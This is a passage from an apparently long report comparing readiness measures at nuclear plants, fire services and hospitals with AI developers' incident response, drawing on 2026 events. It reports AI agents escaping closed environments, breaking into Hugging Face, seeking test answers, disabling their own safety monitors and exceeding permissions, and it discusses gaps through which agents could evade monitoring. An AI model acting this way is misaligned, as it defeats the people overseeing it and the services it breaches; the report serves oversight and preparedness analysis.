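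The Columbia accident has nothing close to a comparison group. No other space agency was flying shuttles with a full workforce, and there had been only 113 shuttle flights, two of which ended in the loss of the shuttle. The Navy, by contrast, had many similar ships, and some of those based in Japan also had lapsed certifications but did not collide.

The inquiries are still useful because investigators had access to emails, recordings and witnesses that outsiders rarely see. Their reports can show how a warning failed to reach somebody or why a crew was untrained, but they are much less reliable for estimating how likely a given cut is to cause an accident. The most persuasive parts are those that do not depend on hindsight, such as GAO's 2015 warning and the shuttle engineers' requests for pictures while Columbia was still in orbit.

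### Emergency reallocation in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both had to reverse direction in 2026 by taking people and compute away from other work. The table shows the work each company stopped.

| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the environments used in reinforcement learning | About a month, from April |
| Anthropic | Most new product features | From April; most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer |
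| OpenAI | Research runs of advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July, with each type of work resuming separately |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | A large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Length unknown; resumed by 31 August |
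| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models, after the September escape | 11 days, until 1 October |

OpenAI paused only some of its work in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes the pause as narrower than the word implies, and Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. But in September, a spokesperson explaining why OpenAI's Astra model was some weeks late told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". The company's written accounts are more precise and probably more accurate.

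OpenAI cut back advanced research more than any other work. It refers to "great cost and delays" without giving a figure. It also says that it redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but not how many people it moved, where they came from or how long they stayed. The recovery was uneven. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had restarted its large run by 1 September but was still holding back some smaller experiments. A researcher working on one of those experiments could have waited longer than the people responsible for the most important model.

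Emergencies can disrupt safety work too. OpenAI tried to prevent this by moving safety and alignment jobs to its more secure environments first. Anthropic suspended hacking tests, which measure how dangerous an unreleased model is. The suspension was reasonable while the tests were putting other companies at risk, but for a time Anthropic knew less about its newest models than it otherwise would have.

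Anthropic says it sent about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and that some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its old work. The moves were a planned response to growing risk, not an emergency reaction to the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions them alongside the pauses that followed Anthropic's July disclosures, but Anthropic dates the effort to early April.

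The security effort also failed to prevent the break-ins. The engineers closed off unnecessary network traffic, removed old systems and reduced the number of accounts with access to sensitive data. Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The earliest of the three break-ins happened in April, the month the effort began. It seems to have gone unrecognised for about three months, because Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI announced its own incident on 21 July. Another 150 engineers would not have helped if they too had been working on Anthropic's own systems.

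Anthropic's freeze on training environments is a better example of a company recovering from overload. By the spring, its staff were creating environments faster than its review system could check them, because people had to decide each case that the automated reviewers flagged. Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month rather than asking the reviewers to work harder. It rebuilt the review process and told the environments' creators to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repair. In Repenning and Sterman's terms, it accepted lower output in exchange for greater capability.

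The invented backlog shows why a freeze can work when hiring doesn't. In month eight, with 114 repairs open, even ten people could no longer catch up. If the developer instead kept its eight people and paused enough work to cut new repairs from 90 a month to 45, they would clear the backlog in five months.

A freeze does not fix every problem. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening its rules for dismissing warnings, which will give its reviewers more work.

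It is too early to tell how well OpenAI's reallocation worked. An agent still escaped in September, after the first pause and the staff moves, but a monitor caught it within minutes. According to The Tribune, when OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring on a simulation of the July incident, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. The result is encouraging, but a simulation of a known attack is an easier test than a new attack. OpenAI was also making organisational changes at the time, including the disputed breakup of its preparedness team, which Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* links to a streamlining effort before the company's planned stock market listing.

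Competition makes it harder to keep people on security work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training. Neither company has said how it will make up for the lost time. If managers ask returning engineers to catch up on months of delayed features, those engineers may take the same shortcuts that made the security work necessary.

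### Borrowed staff and permanent reserves

Borrowed staff can do some of a trained response team's work very well. Anthropic's engineers had months to work, clear goals and a fixed standard to meet, and many of them presumably knew the company's software already. Closing network routes and retiring old systems are much like their normal work. OpenAI's engineers were in a similar position when they moved research jobs to safer environments.

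A developer can reasonably plan to borrow people for repairs and long investigations, but it needs its own trained people for the first few hours of an incident. A borrowed engineer assessing an alert at three in the morning may not know what the agent was supposed to do, which logs to trust or who can stop the run, and she has no time to find out. The sailors from the Antietam were in the same position, because they were trained sailors but had not been trained on that ship.

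There are good reasons not to keep too many of those people permanently. Employing 20 extra responders at $400,000 each would cost a developer $8 million a year, and they might have little to do. The same money could pay for better containment tools, which work at any hour, or for fixing faults before they cause incidents. Repenning and Sterman would probably prefer fixing faults.

Responders in a large reserve also get less practice. If a developer has four severe incidents a year and two responders handle each one, each person handles an average of one a year on a team of eight, or one every two years on a team of 16. Some might leave without ever handling one, and the developer would have many qualified responders with very little experience.

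These arguments are strongest against staff who only wait for incidents. They are weaker against a team that spends its quiet days on repairs, because repairs keep the team familiar with the systems and reduce later demand. In the invented backlog, eight people were busy every day and still fell behind, while ten had a little time to spare. The two extra people looked like waste in a normal month, and cutting them would probably have seemed right for at least half a year.

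## How do high-reliability organisations measure readiness?

Before an emergency happens, a manager deciding whether to keep two responders who seem idle needs to know what they add. Accident records help little when accidents are rare.

The US has 95 operating commercial reactors, according to NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. If they all ran for ten years without damage to a reactor core, they would accumulate 950 accident-free reactor-years. A statistical rule of thumb holds that if nothing has gone wrong in *n* trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which in this case is one accident every 317 reactor-years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US plants, treats a decline in performance as unacceptable if it would add more than one core-damage accident every 10,000 reactor-years. The fleet would have to run for more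 than 300 years without a core-damage accident to show from its record alone that the rate was below one in 10,000 reactor-years.

A clean accident record can also reflect low demand rather than readiness, since a fire station that gets no calls has no failures. The failure-to-rescue rate avoids this problem by counting deaths only among patients who had a complication. Hospitals have thousands of complications to study, but most nuclear plants never have a serious emergency. Regulators therefore also measure inputs, such as staff on shift and working equipment, and performance, such as how quickly a crew completes a drill.

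Inputs such as staffing levels are easy to check on any day, but a full shift of badly trained people would still pass. The NRC once considered scoring plants on whether they had carried out their emergency training, but rejected the idea because completing a course does not guarantee that somebody can do the job. Drills are closer to a real emergency, but they show only how the participants performed that day. An organisation needs both measures, because good drill results are little help if half the team is absent during an emergency.

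### Minimum staff at a nuclear plant

In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a minimum number of licensed operators for every shift. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* traces the rule to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A site with one running reactor must have two senior operators and two other operators on shift. One senior operator must be in the control room at all times, with another licensed person at the controls. If the plant has six crews, as the NRC assumes in some calculations, those four posts require 24 licensed people.

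One nuclear plant's specifications, published by the NRC, allow a senior operator to fill in for an ordinary operator, and an ordinary operator to fill in for someone without a licence. They do not provide for substitutions in the other direction.

US federal regulations (eCFR) also require operators to stay in practice by working at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming their duties. The US Navy had no comparable bar in 2017, when it let ships sail with lapsed certifications.

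NRC's *Conditions of licenses* makes minimum operator staffing a condition of every operating licence, so a plant that falls below the minimum breaches its licence. But the standard technical specifications for US reactors allow a shift to fall below it for up to two hours if somebody is unexpectedly absent, provided the plant acts immediately to replace them. A colleague from the previous shift may stay on, though federal fatigue rules normally limit that person to 16 hours' work in any 24 and 72 hours in any week. Managers can waive a limit under strict conditions. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* advises a plant to send a security officer home as soon as a colleague's presence makes staffing sufficient.

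For some new types of reactor, the NRC has moved away from a fixed staffing minimum. Applicants must propose and justify their own staffing levels, and the NRC checks that these suit the plant's design and the operators' workload. This fits staffing to the work better than one number for every plant, but it depends on applicants estimating the workload honestly.

### Getting reinforcements to the plant

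The people on shift at a nuclear plant have to handle an emergency on their own until help arrives. Federal guidance from 1980 set targets of 30 minutes for the first group of extra responders and 60 for the second. A 2019 revision relaxed these to 60 and 90 minutes, and each plant sets its own deadlines in its emergency plan. Since 2011, plants have also had to analyse what everyone on shift would do in an emergency, to make sure nobody has two urgent jobs at once. The same analysis would probably be useful to an AI developer whose only on-call engineer is also the only person who can approve a shutdown.

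The NRC's public performance indicators do not measure whether a plant's reinforcements would arrive in time, which is one of the most basic questions about surge capacity. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the agency considered an indicator based on tests of calling staff in, but rejected it because plants' programmes differed greatly and no rule required such tests. Inspectors can still look at a plant's call-in arrangements.

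### The three preparedness indicators

US nuclear plants report three indicators of emergency preparedness to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Each result is Green, White or Yellow, in order of increasing concern. In this area, only NRC inspections can lead to a Red rating, the worst.

| Indicator | Calculation | White | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill and exercise performance | Timely and accurate decisions as a share of all scored opportunities, over eight quarters | Below 90% | Below 70% |
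| Drill participation | Key responders who took part in a drill, exercise or real event in the last eight quarters, as a share of all key responders | Below 80% | Below 60% |
| Facility and equipment readiness | Number of times in a quarter that the plant could not perform an essential emergency function for over 168 hours and had no substitute arrangement | 1 or 2 | 3 or more |

The drill indicator covers three tasks. Staff must assign the event to one of four emergency classes, notify state and local authorities, and recommend how to protect the public, for example by evacuating an area. *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, lists the classes as unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Plants normally have 15 minutes to choose the class and another 15 to notify the authorities.

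A single wrong entry on the notification form can fail the whole opportunity, according to a request for changes published by the NRC. Under the proposed change, entries the authorities don't need for protecting the public would count for less. That is reasonable, since a wrong wind direction could send people the wrong way, unlike a minor clerical error. But a simple rule leaves less room for argument about whether a crew passed.

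The newest indicator, for equipment, replaced one for warning sirens in January 2025. Plants had reported how often their sirens worked in tests, and had to reach 94% to stay Green. A national system that can send alerts to mobile phones is replacing the sirens, so the old indicator would eventually have had no data. The new one covers the centres from which a plant would manage an emergency and the equipment its emergency plan depends on. Its main weakness is the 168-hour limit. An emergency centre could be out of action for six days without affecting the score, even though the plant couldn't use it if an accident happened during that time.

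### Scoring an invented plant

Suppose a plant with one reactor follows a pattern similar to the one the NRC assumed when it designed the drill indicator. In two years it holds seven full-scale drills, each with eight scored decisions. It also tests six crews in a simulator twice a year, with two scored decisions each time. That makes 56 decisions in the drills and 48 in the simulator, or 104 in total. The crews get 93 right:

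$$\frac{93}{104} \times 100 = 89.4\%$$

The plant is White. If it had got one more decision right, it would have scored 90.4% and stayed Green.

The plant also has 60 key responders, 51 of whom (85%) have taken part in a drill in the past two years, so its participation is Green. If ten of the 51 leave and the plant hires ten people who have never drilled there, the headcount stays at 60 but participation falls to 41 out of 60, or 68%, which is White. The indicator shows lost experience within a quarter, so in this respect it is more useful than the staffing totals that AI developers publish.

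A White result brings an extra inspection, in which the NRC checks whether the plant has found and fixed the cause of the problem. A Yellow result brings a more demanding one. Poor drill scores do not automatically shut a reactor, because the NRC found no risk calculation that could link a particular score to a mandatory shutdown. In most years few plants need an extra inspection. NEI Magazine reports that 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top performance category for 2025 and the other five were in the second.

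Until recently, several White results together could also move a plant into a third, stricter category. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the Commission's decision in January to stop combining them in this way. A single White result can be bad luck, so a mild response makes sense. Several at once are much less likely to be bad luck and may share a cause, such as a staff shortage, so the old rule seems better suited to catching a general decline.

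### Fire engines and airport runways

Fire services measure readiness by how quickly crews respond. The main US standard for professional crews has been NFPA 1710, from the National Fire Protection Association, which planned to merge it with related standards as NFPA 1750. Under the 2020 edition, crews called to a fire have a turnout time of 80 seconds to get ready and leave the station. The first engine then has 240 seconds to reach the scene, and for most buildings the full first group of vehicles has 480 seconds. A department should meet each limit on at least 90% of calls. The standard also requires at least four firefighters per engine, so a department cannot meet it by sending engines quickly with too few people. It is voluntary unless a local government adopts it.

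The Federal Aviation Administration uses a simpler test for airports. When an inspector asks, at least one fire vehicle must drive from its post to the midpoint of the farthest runway used by airlines and begin spraying within three minutes of the alarm. All other required vehicles must do the same within four minutes. The drill tests the alarm, crew, vehicle and pump together, and a problem with any of them can cause the airport to fail. But it is a single run, often in daylight with staff who expect the inspector, so passing shows that the airport can respond in three minutes but doesn't show that it usually will.

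If an airport loses a fire vehicle and cannot restore the required capacity within 48 hours, it generally may accept only the flights that its remaining vehicles can adequately protect. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to run fewer agents whenever it has too few responders on call.

### What averages hide

Suppose two fire stations each answer 100 calls. The crew at the first takes 70 seconds to leave on every call. The crew at the second takes 50 seconds on 85 calls and 180 seconds on the other 15, all at night. Their averages are almost the same, at 70 and 69.5 seconds. But the first station meets the 80-second limit on every call, while the second meets it on only 85% of calls and fails the standard.

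The average hides the second station's slow responses at night because it offsets them with fast daytime ones, which don't help people whose houses burn at night. The 90th percentile, however, the time within which a crew completes 90% of its turnouts, is 70 seconds at the first station and 180 at the second.

Percentile standards can also hide poor performance. A station that failed to send anyone to 5% of its calls could still meet a 90% standard. A department that meets its separate turnout and travel limits may also miss the combined limit more often than it appears to. If it meets each limit on 90% of calls and the delays are independent, it meets both on only 81%. With just ten incidents a year, the 90th percentile depends on one or two events, so an organisation with so few would do better to look at each slow response individually.

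### Asking the people who do the work

In *The Safety Organizing Scale* (2007), Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe tried to measure behaviour that cannot be timed, such as whether a nurse would mention a colleague's mistake. They wrote nine statements about everyday work, based on the five features of high-reliability organisations that Sutcliffe had described with Karl Weick. Nurses rated how well each statement described their unit, from one to seven. One statement reads, "We talk about mistakes and ways to learn from them." Others cover whether nurses know each other's skills, spend time identifying what must not go wrong, and pool their expertise in a crisis.

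Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 units at 13 US hospitals. Units with higher survey scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the following six months. Because these incidents happened after the survey, they could not have influenced the nurses' answers. Scores also varied between units in the same hospital, so a hospital-wide average could hide a weak unit.

The study does not show that better teamwork prevented the errors, because units with more staff or less difficult patients might both score higher and make fewer mistakes. The counts also included only reported errors. In a 1990s study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that those with better leadership recorded more errors, apparently because nurses there felt safer admitting them. If Vogus and Sutcliffe's high-scoring units were also more open, their true advantage may have been larger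 than the recorded one. But if nurses in some units gave flattering answers and did not report mistakes, the apparent advantage could be false.

In a second 2007 study, covering 78 units in ten hospitals, Vogus and Sutcliffe found that high survey scores were more strongly associated with fewer errors where nurses trusted their manager or used standard treatment plans. This makes sense, since talking about mistakes achieves little if nobody acts on them. A good survey score is therefore no substitute for staff and procedures. A survey is most useful for noticing that one team has stopped discussing its problems, and it stops being useful for this once managers reward teams for high scores.

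### Indicators that are always green

No US nuclear plant's preparedness indicators seem to have fallen below Green between 2015 and 2024. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that, across all the NRC's indicators, there were 86% fewer results worse than Green per year in that decade than in the previous 15 years. All the worse-than-Green results in that decade involved a disturbance in a plant's operation, such as an unplanned shutdown.

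The way the NRC set the drill threshold partly supports a possible objection that an indicator which never changes measures nothing. The NRC estimated from inspection reports that plants got about 96% of decisions right between 1994 and 1997, counting a decision as correct if inspectors had not recorded a problem. It took the square root of this percentage as the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and got 9.7 points. It subtracted that from the average to get about 87%, then rounded up to 90%. The NRC admits that this was not rigorous. For the invented plant's 104 decisions, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of only 1.9 points, so the threshold is about three standard deviations below the average instead of one.

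At that distance, an average plant would turn White by chance in about three of every 1,000 two-year periods. The US has roughly 55 nuclear sites, which makes about 275 such periods in a decade. If every site were like the invented plant and performed at the 1990s average, the NRC would expect fewer than one White result in that decade. Ten years of Green therefore does not suggest that anyone cheated or that plants have improved.

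The indicator still has some value as a minimum standard. A plant whose staff got only 85% of decisions right would have about a 92% chance of turning White in any two-year period, so few such plants could have stayed Green for a decade. The indicator can detect weak performance this reliably only because plants have so many scored decisions. An organisation with the same success rate but only ten scored decisions would have a 54% chance of looking Green.

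The NRC has used the good results, among other evidence, to reduce its oversight. In March 2026 it announced changes that will cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%. King's proposal also ends the separate procedure for checking the indicators that plants report, and moves the important parts of that procedure into other inspections, because inspectors had found few serious errors. The NRC names emergency preparedness among the areas where strong performance justifies a lighter burden on plants.

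King's best evidence comes from outside the preparedness indicators. Since 2020, unplanned reactor shutdowns have been about half as frequent as in the first five years of the programme, and events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60% since 2000. A shutdown would be hard to hide, so the improvement is probably real. But these figures show that plants have become better at preventing emergencies, not at responding to them, and a plant that has had no emergency for 20 years may have few people who have ever handled one.

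A later memo from the NRC (2026) allows staff to restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly, but they would have to notice the decline with fewer inspection hours. The records will also be harder to compare over time. Since 18 May 2026, inspectors no longer report as findings all the deficiencies they identify, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A fall in findings after that date could simply reflect the new rules.

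The NRC is itself short of staff. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that seven of its offices at plants were less than 90% staffed at some point in 2025, an improvement on earlier years. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Experienced inspectors are the most likely to notice a problem that no indicator covers.

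### Rehearsed drills and gaming

When the NRC designed its drill indicator, it worried that a plant could send the same few people to every drill and coach them through "dress rehearsals", so it added the participation indicator. A drill counts towards participation only if its results also count towards the performance score, so a plant cannot meet the participation target with easy, unscored sessions. Canada's regulator, the CNSC, also collects data on how many key responders take part in drills.

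The participation indicator guards against hand-picked teams better than it guards against rehearsed scripts. If all 60 responders practise the same accident, the plant will score 100% for participation but may still be unready for a different one. Some NRC inspectors also thought the 80% threshold was too lenient to mean much. The agency had no past data to base it on, and agreed the figure with the industry.

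A plant can also improve its score by holding more drills. The invented plant scored 89.4% with 11 mistakes. If it holds one more full-scale drill and gets all eight decisions right, it rises to 101 out of 112, or 90.2%, and is Green again. The NRC knew this and considered it an advantage, because plants with falling scores would choose to practise more. That reasoning is sound if the extra drill involves the crew that made the mistakes. If the plant gives the drill to its best crew, the score rises but the weak crew doesn't improve.

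NEI's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023) contains a draft measure that a plant could not improve by holding extra drills. It counts how often responders failed to meet an objective over eight quarters, and turns Yellow at two failures. But each extra drill is another chance to fail, so managers worried about their plant's rating would hold as few as possible. The NRC had also rejected a similar indicator years earlier because plants set their own drill objectives and judged success differently. The idea may be reconsidered, since the NRC (2026) proposed in July to open performance-based emergency planning to all types of reactor.

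Some measures can make an emergency more dangerous. One US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) indicator counts unplanned shutdowns, including those that operators start by hand. Industry representatives warned that, to avoid adding to the count, an operator might hesitate to shut down a reactor that needed it. The NRC tested a replacement for six months but kept the original because the new version would have missed some shutdowns. The industry's warning was self-interested but sensible, and it also applies to AI developers that count halted training runs against the responders who halted them.

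Plants calculate their own scores, so they could make mistakes or cheat. They use a guideline that the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance* describes as a joint product of the agency and the industry. At one plant, the NRC found discrepancies in the siren data and set the indicator to White until the plant could report accurately. Outside checks are meant to catch such errors, which is one reason to regret the end of the separate checking procedure, even if it rarely found anything serious.

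Outsiders can also make drills harder to rehearse. In the NRC's security exercises, a mock attack force tries to get into a nuclear plant. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the agency will stop leading these exercises by 2028 and will observe while plant operators run their own. Operators know their plants' weak points better than a visiting team does and could design more realistic attacks, but they also have more to lose if the attackers win.

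### Reliable or lucky?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good organisation could make some systems safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small faults combine in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Nuclear reactors were his main example. He thought adding safety devices could make matters worse by making the system more complex.

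Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested this view against the Berkeley researchers' more hopeful one in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the US nuclear arsenal, which looked like a success for high reliability because it had never had an accidental detonation. He found a long series of near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

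Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin replied that they had never claimed such organisations could avoid every failure. They wanted to explain how some managed hazardous work so well for so long, and thought Perrow's theory did little to explain that. They also saw the two approaches as less opposed than Sagan did. Later critics, including the engineer Nancy Leveson, argued that aircraft carriers and air traffic control were not as complex or tightly coupled as the systems Perrow had in mind, so their good records did not refute his theory.

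Luck could explain more of high-reliability organisations' safety records than it seems. Suppose 50 organisations each have a 2% chance of a serious accident every year. After 20 years, about 33 of them will have had none. Researchers who visited those 33 would find habits that seemed to explain their success, but the other 17 might have had the same habits.

This objection is much weaker for work that an organisation does thousands of times. An aircraft carrier's crew can land more than 100 aircraft in a day, and a crew that was merely lucky would soon have a crash. A carrier crew's safety record is therefore good evidence that it can handle the failures it meets regularly, but poor evidence about the accidents Perrow was writing about, which involve rare combinations of faults that have never occurred before. Drills have the same limitation, because somebody has to think of a failure before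 a crew can practise responding to it.

A near miss can therefore support either side, depending on what stopped it. If a planned safeguard worked, such as a second person checking an order, the organisation has some reason to trust that safeguard next time. Stopping the 1962 take-off seems to have depended on an officer reaching the runway in time, which nobody could have guaranteed from a readiness score.

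## How can an AI developer test its own readiness?

AI developers have no agreed way to score their readiness, as nuclear plants and fire services do. A developer could start with five measures, using records it probably already keeps or could easily collect. The table shows the calculations for an invented company over one quarter.

| Measure | Calculation | Invented quarter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
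| Monitoring coverage | Agent sessions the monitor examined, as a share of all agent sessions | 2.43 million of 3 million | 81% |
| Test alerts answered in time | Test alerts that responders assessed correctly within 30 minutes, as a share of all those sent | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| Time to stop a named run | Minutes from the order to the run's last action | 1, 2, 2, 4 and 95 minutes | Median 2, slowest 95 |
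| Shifts fully staffed | Shifts with a trained person in every required role, as a share of all shifts | 251 of 273 | 92% |
| Past repairs completed | Repairs finished and retested, as a share of all repairs due by now | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The company had connected 2.7 million sessions to its monitor, so its managers might have reported 90% coverage, but the monitor examined only nine in ten of those sessions, which made the true figure about 81%. To find such a gap, the company has to compare the sessions the monitor actually read with a separate record of everything that ran. Even an accurate coverage figure gives every session equal weight. A developer could have 99% coverage and still miss a test like ExploitGym in the other 1%, so the riskiest work needs its own figure. Coverage also doesn't measure how often the monitor overlooks harmful behaviour in the sessions it examines.

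A test alert is a made-up alert that looks real to the responder. The invented company sent 40 at random times, so only ten arrived in office hours. Responders handled all ten in time, but only 24 of the other 30. An alert counts only if the responder also assesses it correctly, because a quick answer can be wrong, as it was at OpenAI on 27 June. The measure leaves out incidents that never trigger an alert. The company's monitor examines 81% of sessions, and responders handled 85% of the test alerts in time. Even if the monitor never makes a mistake, an incident in a randomly chosen session therefore has only about a 69% chance of being in a session the monitor examines and getting a timely answer.

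When a developer measures how long it takes to stop a run, the slowest drill matters most. In that drill, an agent might have started a program on an outside cloud service that nobody on duty knew how to reach. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a 35-second limit for its stopping tool. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, and Raj reports that OpenAI hopes to reduce it to zero. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent results for Control Room or said how often it has used the system. Removing the delay would be a small gain if the decision to stop takes much longer. In September, the run continued for more than two hours after someone began reviewing the alert. A developer should therefore time both the technical stop and the whole interval from alert to stop.

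The staffing measure is stricter than a headcount because every role has to be filled at once. If a shift needs a security analyst, an alignment researcher and someone with authority to stop a run, and each post is filled 95% of the time, all three will be filled on only about 86% of shifts. Even on a fully staffed shift, people can be exhausted or have far more alerts than they can read.

Repairs are easy to count, but the count doesn't show how much each one matters. The 14 unfinished repairs might all be trivial, or one might leave open the hole that agents use next. The count also leaves out faults that nobody has found. OpenAI could have scored well on this measure in early July, after it rebuilt its package server and closed the known routes through it, but agents soon got back onto the internet by another route.

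### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI has tested its new monitors by running them on recorded behaviour from the July incident. In the test, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their closed environment, and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Tribune, OpenAI believes this would have given responders time to step in "well before our models were able to access external services".

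The timing is a little unclear, because OpenAI's August timeline shows agents back on the public internet about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face. The replay may have started from a later escape, or "more than 30 hours" may be a very cautious figure. Either way, the warning would have come much earlier than the real one.

The result probably overstates how well the monitors would handle a new kind of incident. OpenAI used what it learned from investigating the break-in to make its monitoring better at finding the types of behaviour involved. OpenAI does not say how much the monitors in the replay benefited from this work, but their designers knew about the message board, the stolen credentials and the search for the test's answers.

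Suppose a monitor catches 95% of incidents that resemble ones its designers have studied and 50% of the rest. Replaying the studied incidents would give a detection rate of 95%, but if half of future incidents are unfamiliar, the true rate will be 72.5%. The developer could get a fairer estimate by keeping some incidents secret from the people who build the monitors, or by asking another team to invent attacks those people haven't seen.

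Recorded agents also cannot react to losing access to a server, whereas real agents might change their behaviour. But recordings have one advantage over staged tests, because the agents were not responding to a test of the monitors. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses "eval-awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a concern for tests of known risks. The company also uses adversarial auditing, in which testers actively look for bad behaviour, and monitoring during real work.

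The replay did not test people's judgement either, which was what failed in June. To test the whole response, OpenAI would have to send the replay's alert to an on-call responder who did not recognise the case, then see whether she stopped the run.

Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. The September escape is better evidence because a monitor quickly caught a real event rather than a test OpenAI had prepared. But OpenAI also reported that case itself, and one success cannot establish a detection rate.

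### The test by METR and Redwood Research

Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a more independent test. One worked for METR and the other for Redwood Research. From 21 July to 11 August, they examined how much of OpenAI's agent activity its monitors covered and whether agents could disable or avoid those monitors. They could read OpenAI's code, its internal documents and its monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

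They found several weaknesses, including some that could have let agents keep actions out of the monitors' view and another that could have let a coding agent exceed its permissions. The pair did not catch agents doing any of these things. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that, when agents inside the company ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, only about 75% to 94% of their traffic was eligible for monitoring. If a tenth of that eligible traffic went unreviewed, as may have happened with Codex, true coverage was between 68% and 85%. The width of that range matters because a developer needs to know how much it monitors to set a sensible target.

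The evaluators advised OpenAI to check that its monitoring runs and to retest it periodically. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. A monitoring coverage figure from last quarter can therefore no longer be accurate.

The test offers little assurance about OpenAI's current system because it covered the monitoring in place on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding that monitoring, and the evaluators did not assess the changes. They have not verified OpenAI's repairs either. Early news reports said OpenAI claimed to have fixed every weakness in its production safeguards. According to Diario TI, METR corrected its announcement on 29 October, and OpenAI now says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one repair.

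The evaluators also worked under tight restrictions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them and that they used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary from which the company could remove sensitive details. Some secrecy is reasonable because a full account would help anyone trying to defeat the monitors. But the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so readers cannot tell whether the cuts protected security or the company's reputation.

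Rein had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic. METR (2026) reported in March that he had found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had since fixed, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published assessment of sabotage risk. These results are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies, because the tests covered different systems and the one at Anthropic covered only some of the company's systems. In both cases, one or two outsiders found new problems within three weeks, which suggests a longer search would have found more.

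A developer can estimate how many weaknesses it has not found by having two teams search separately. If one finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. Together the teams have found 14, so about six remain unfound. The method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher.

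### Exercises for people

Since 2006, Google has tested its staff and machines through a company-wide exercise called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), in which it deliberately causes failures in technical systems and office procedures over several days. Kripa Krishnan, who managed the programme, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012).

A test of software would never have revealed some of the failures she describes. In the first exercise, only one person managed to find and use the details of the emergency conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found them, but the line could hold only 40. In another exercise, a data centre supposedly running on generators needed to buy a large amount of diesel without help from headquarters. Google had an emergency spending procedure, but the staff did not know where it was, and an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his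 own credit card.

An AI developer could begin with tabletop discussions, in which staff talk through an invented incident without touching any systems. Google's engineers play a similar game called Wheel of Misfortune, in which one engineer presents an outage and another explains how she would handle it. A two-hour discussion among six people might reveal that nobody knows who can stop another team's training run. But people in a meeting tend to assume that colleagues will answer the phone and that tools will work.

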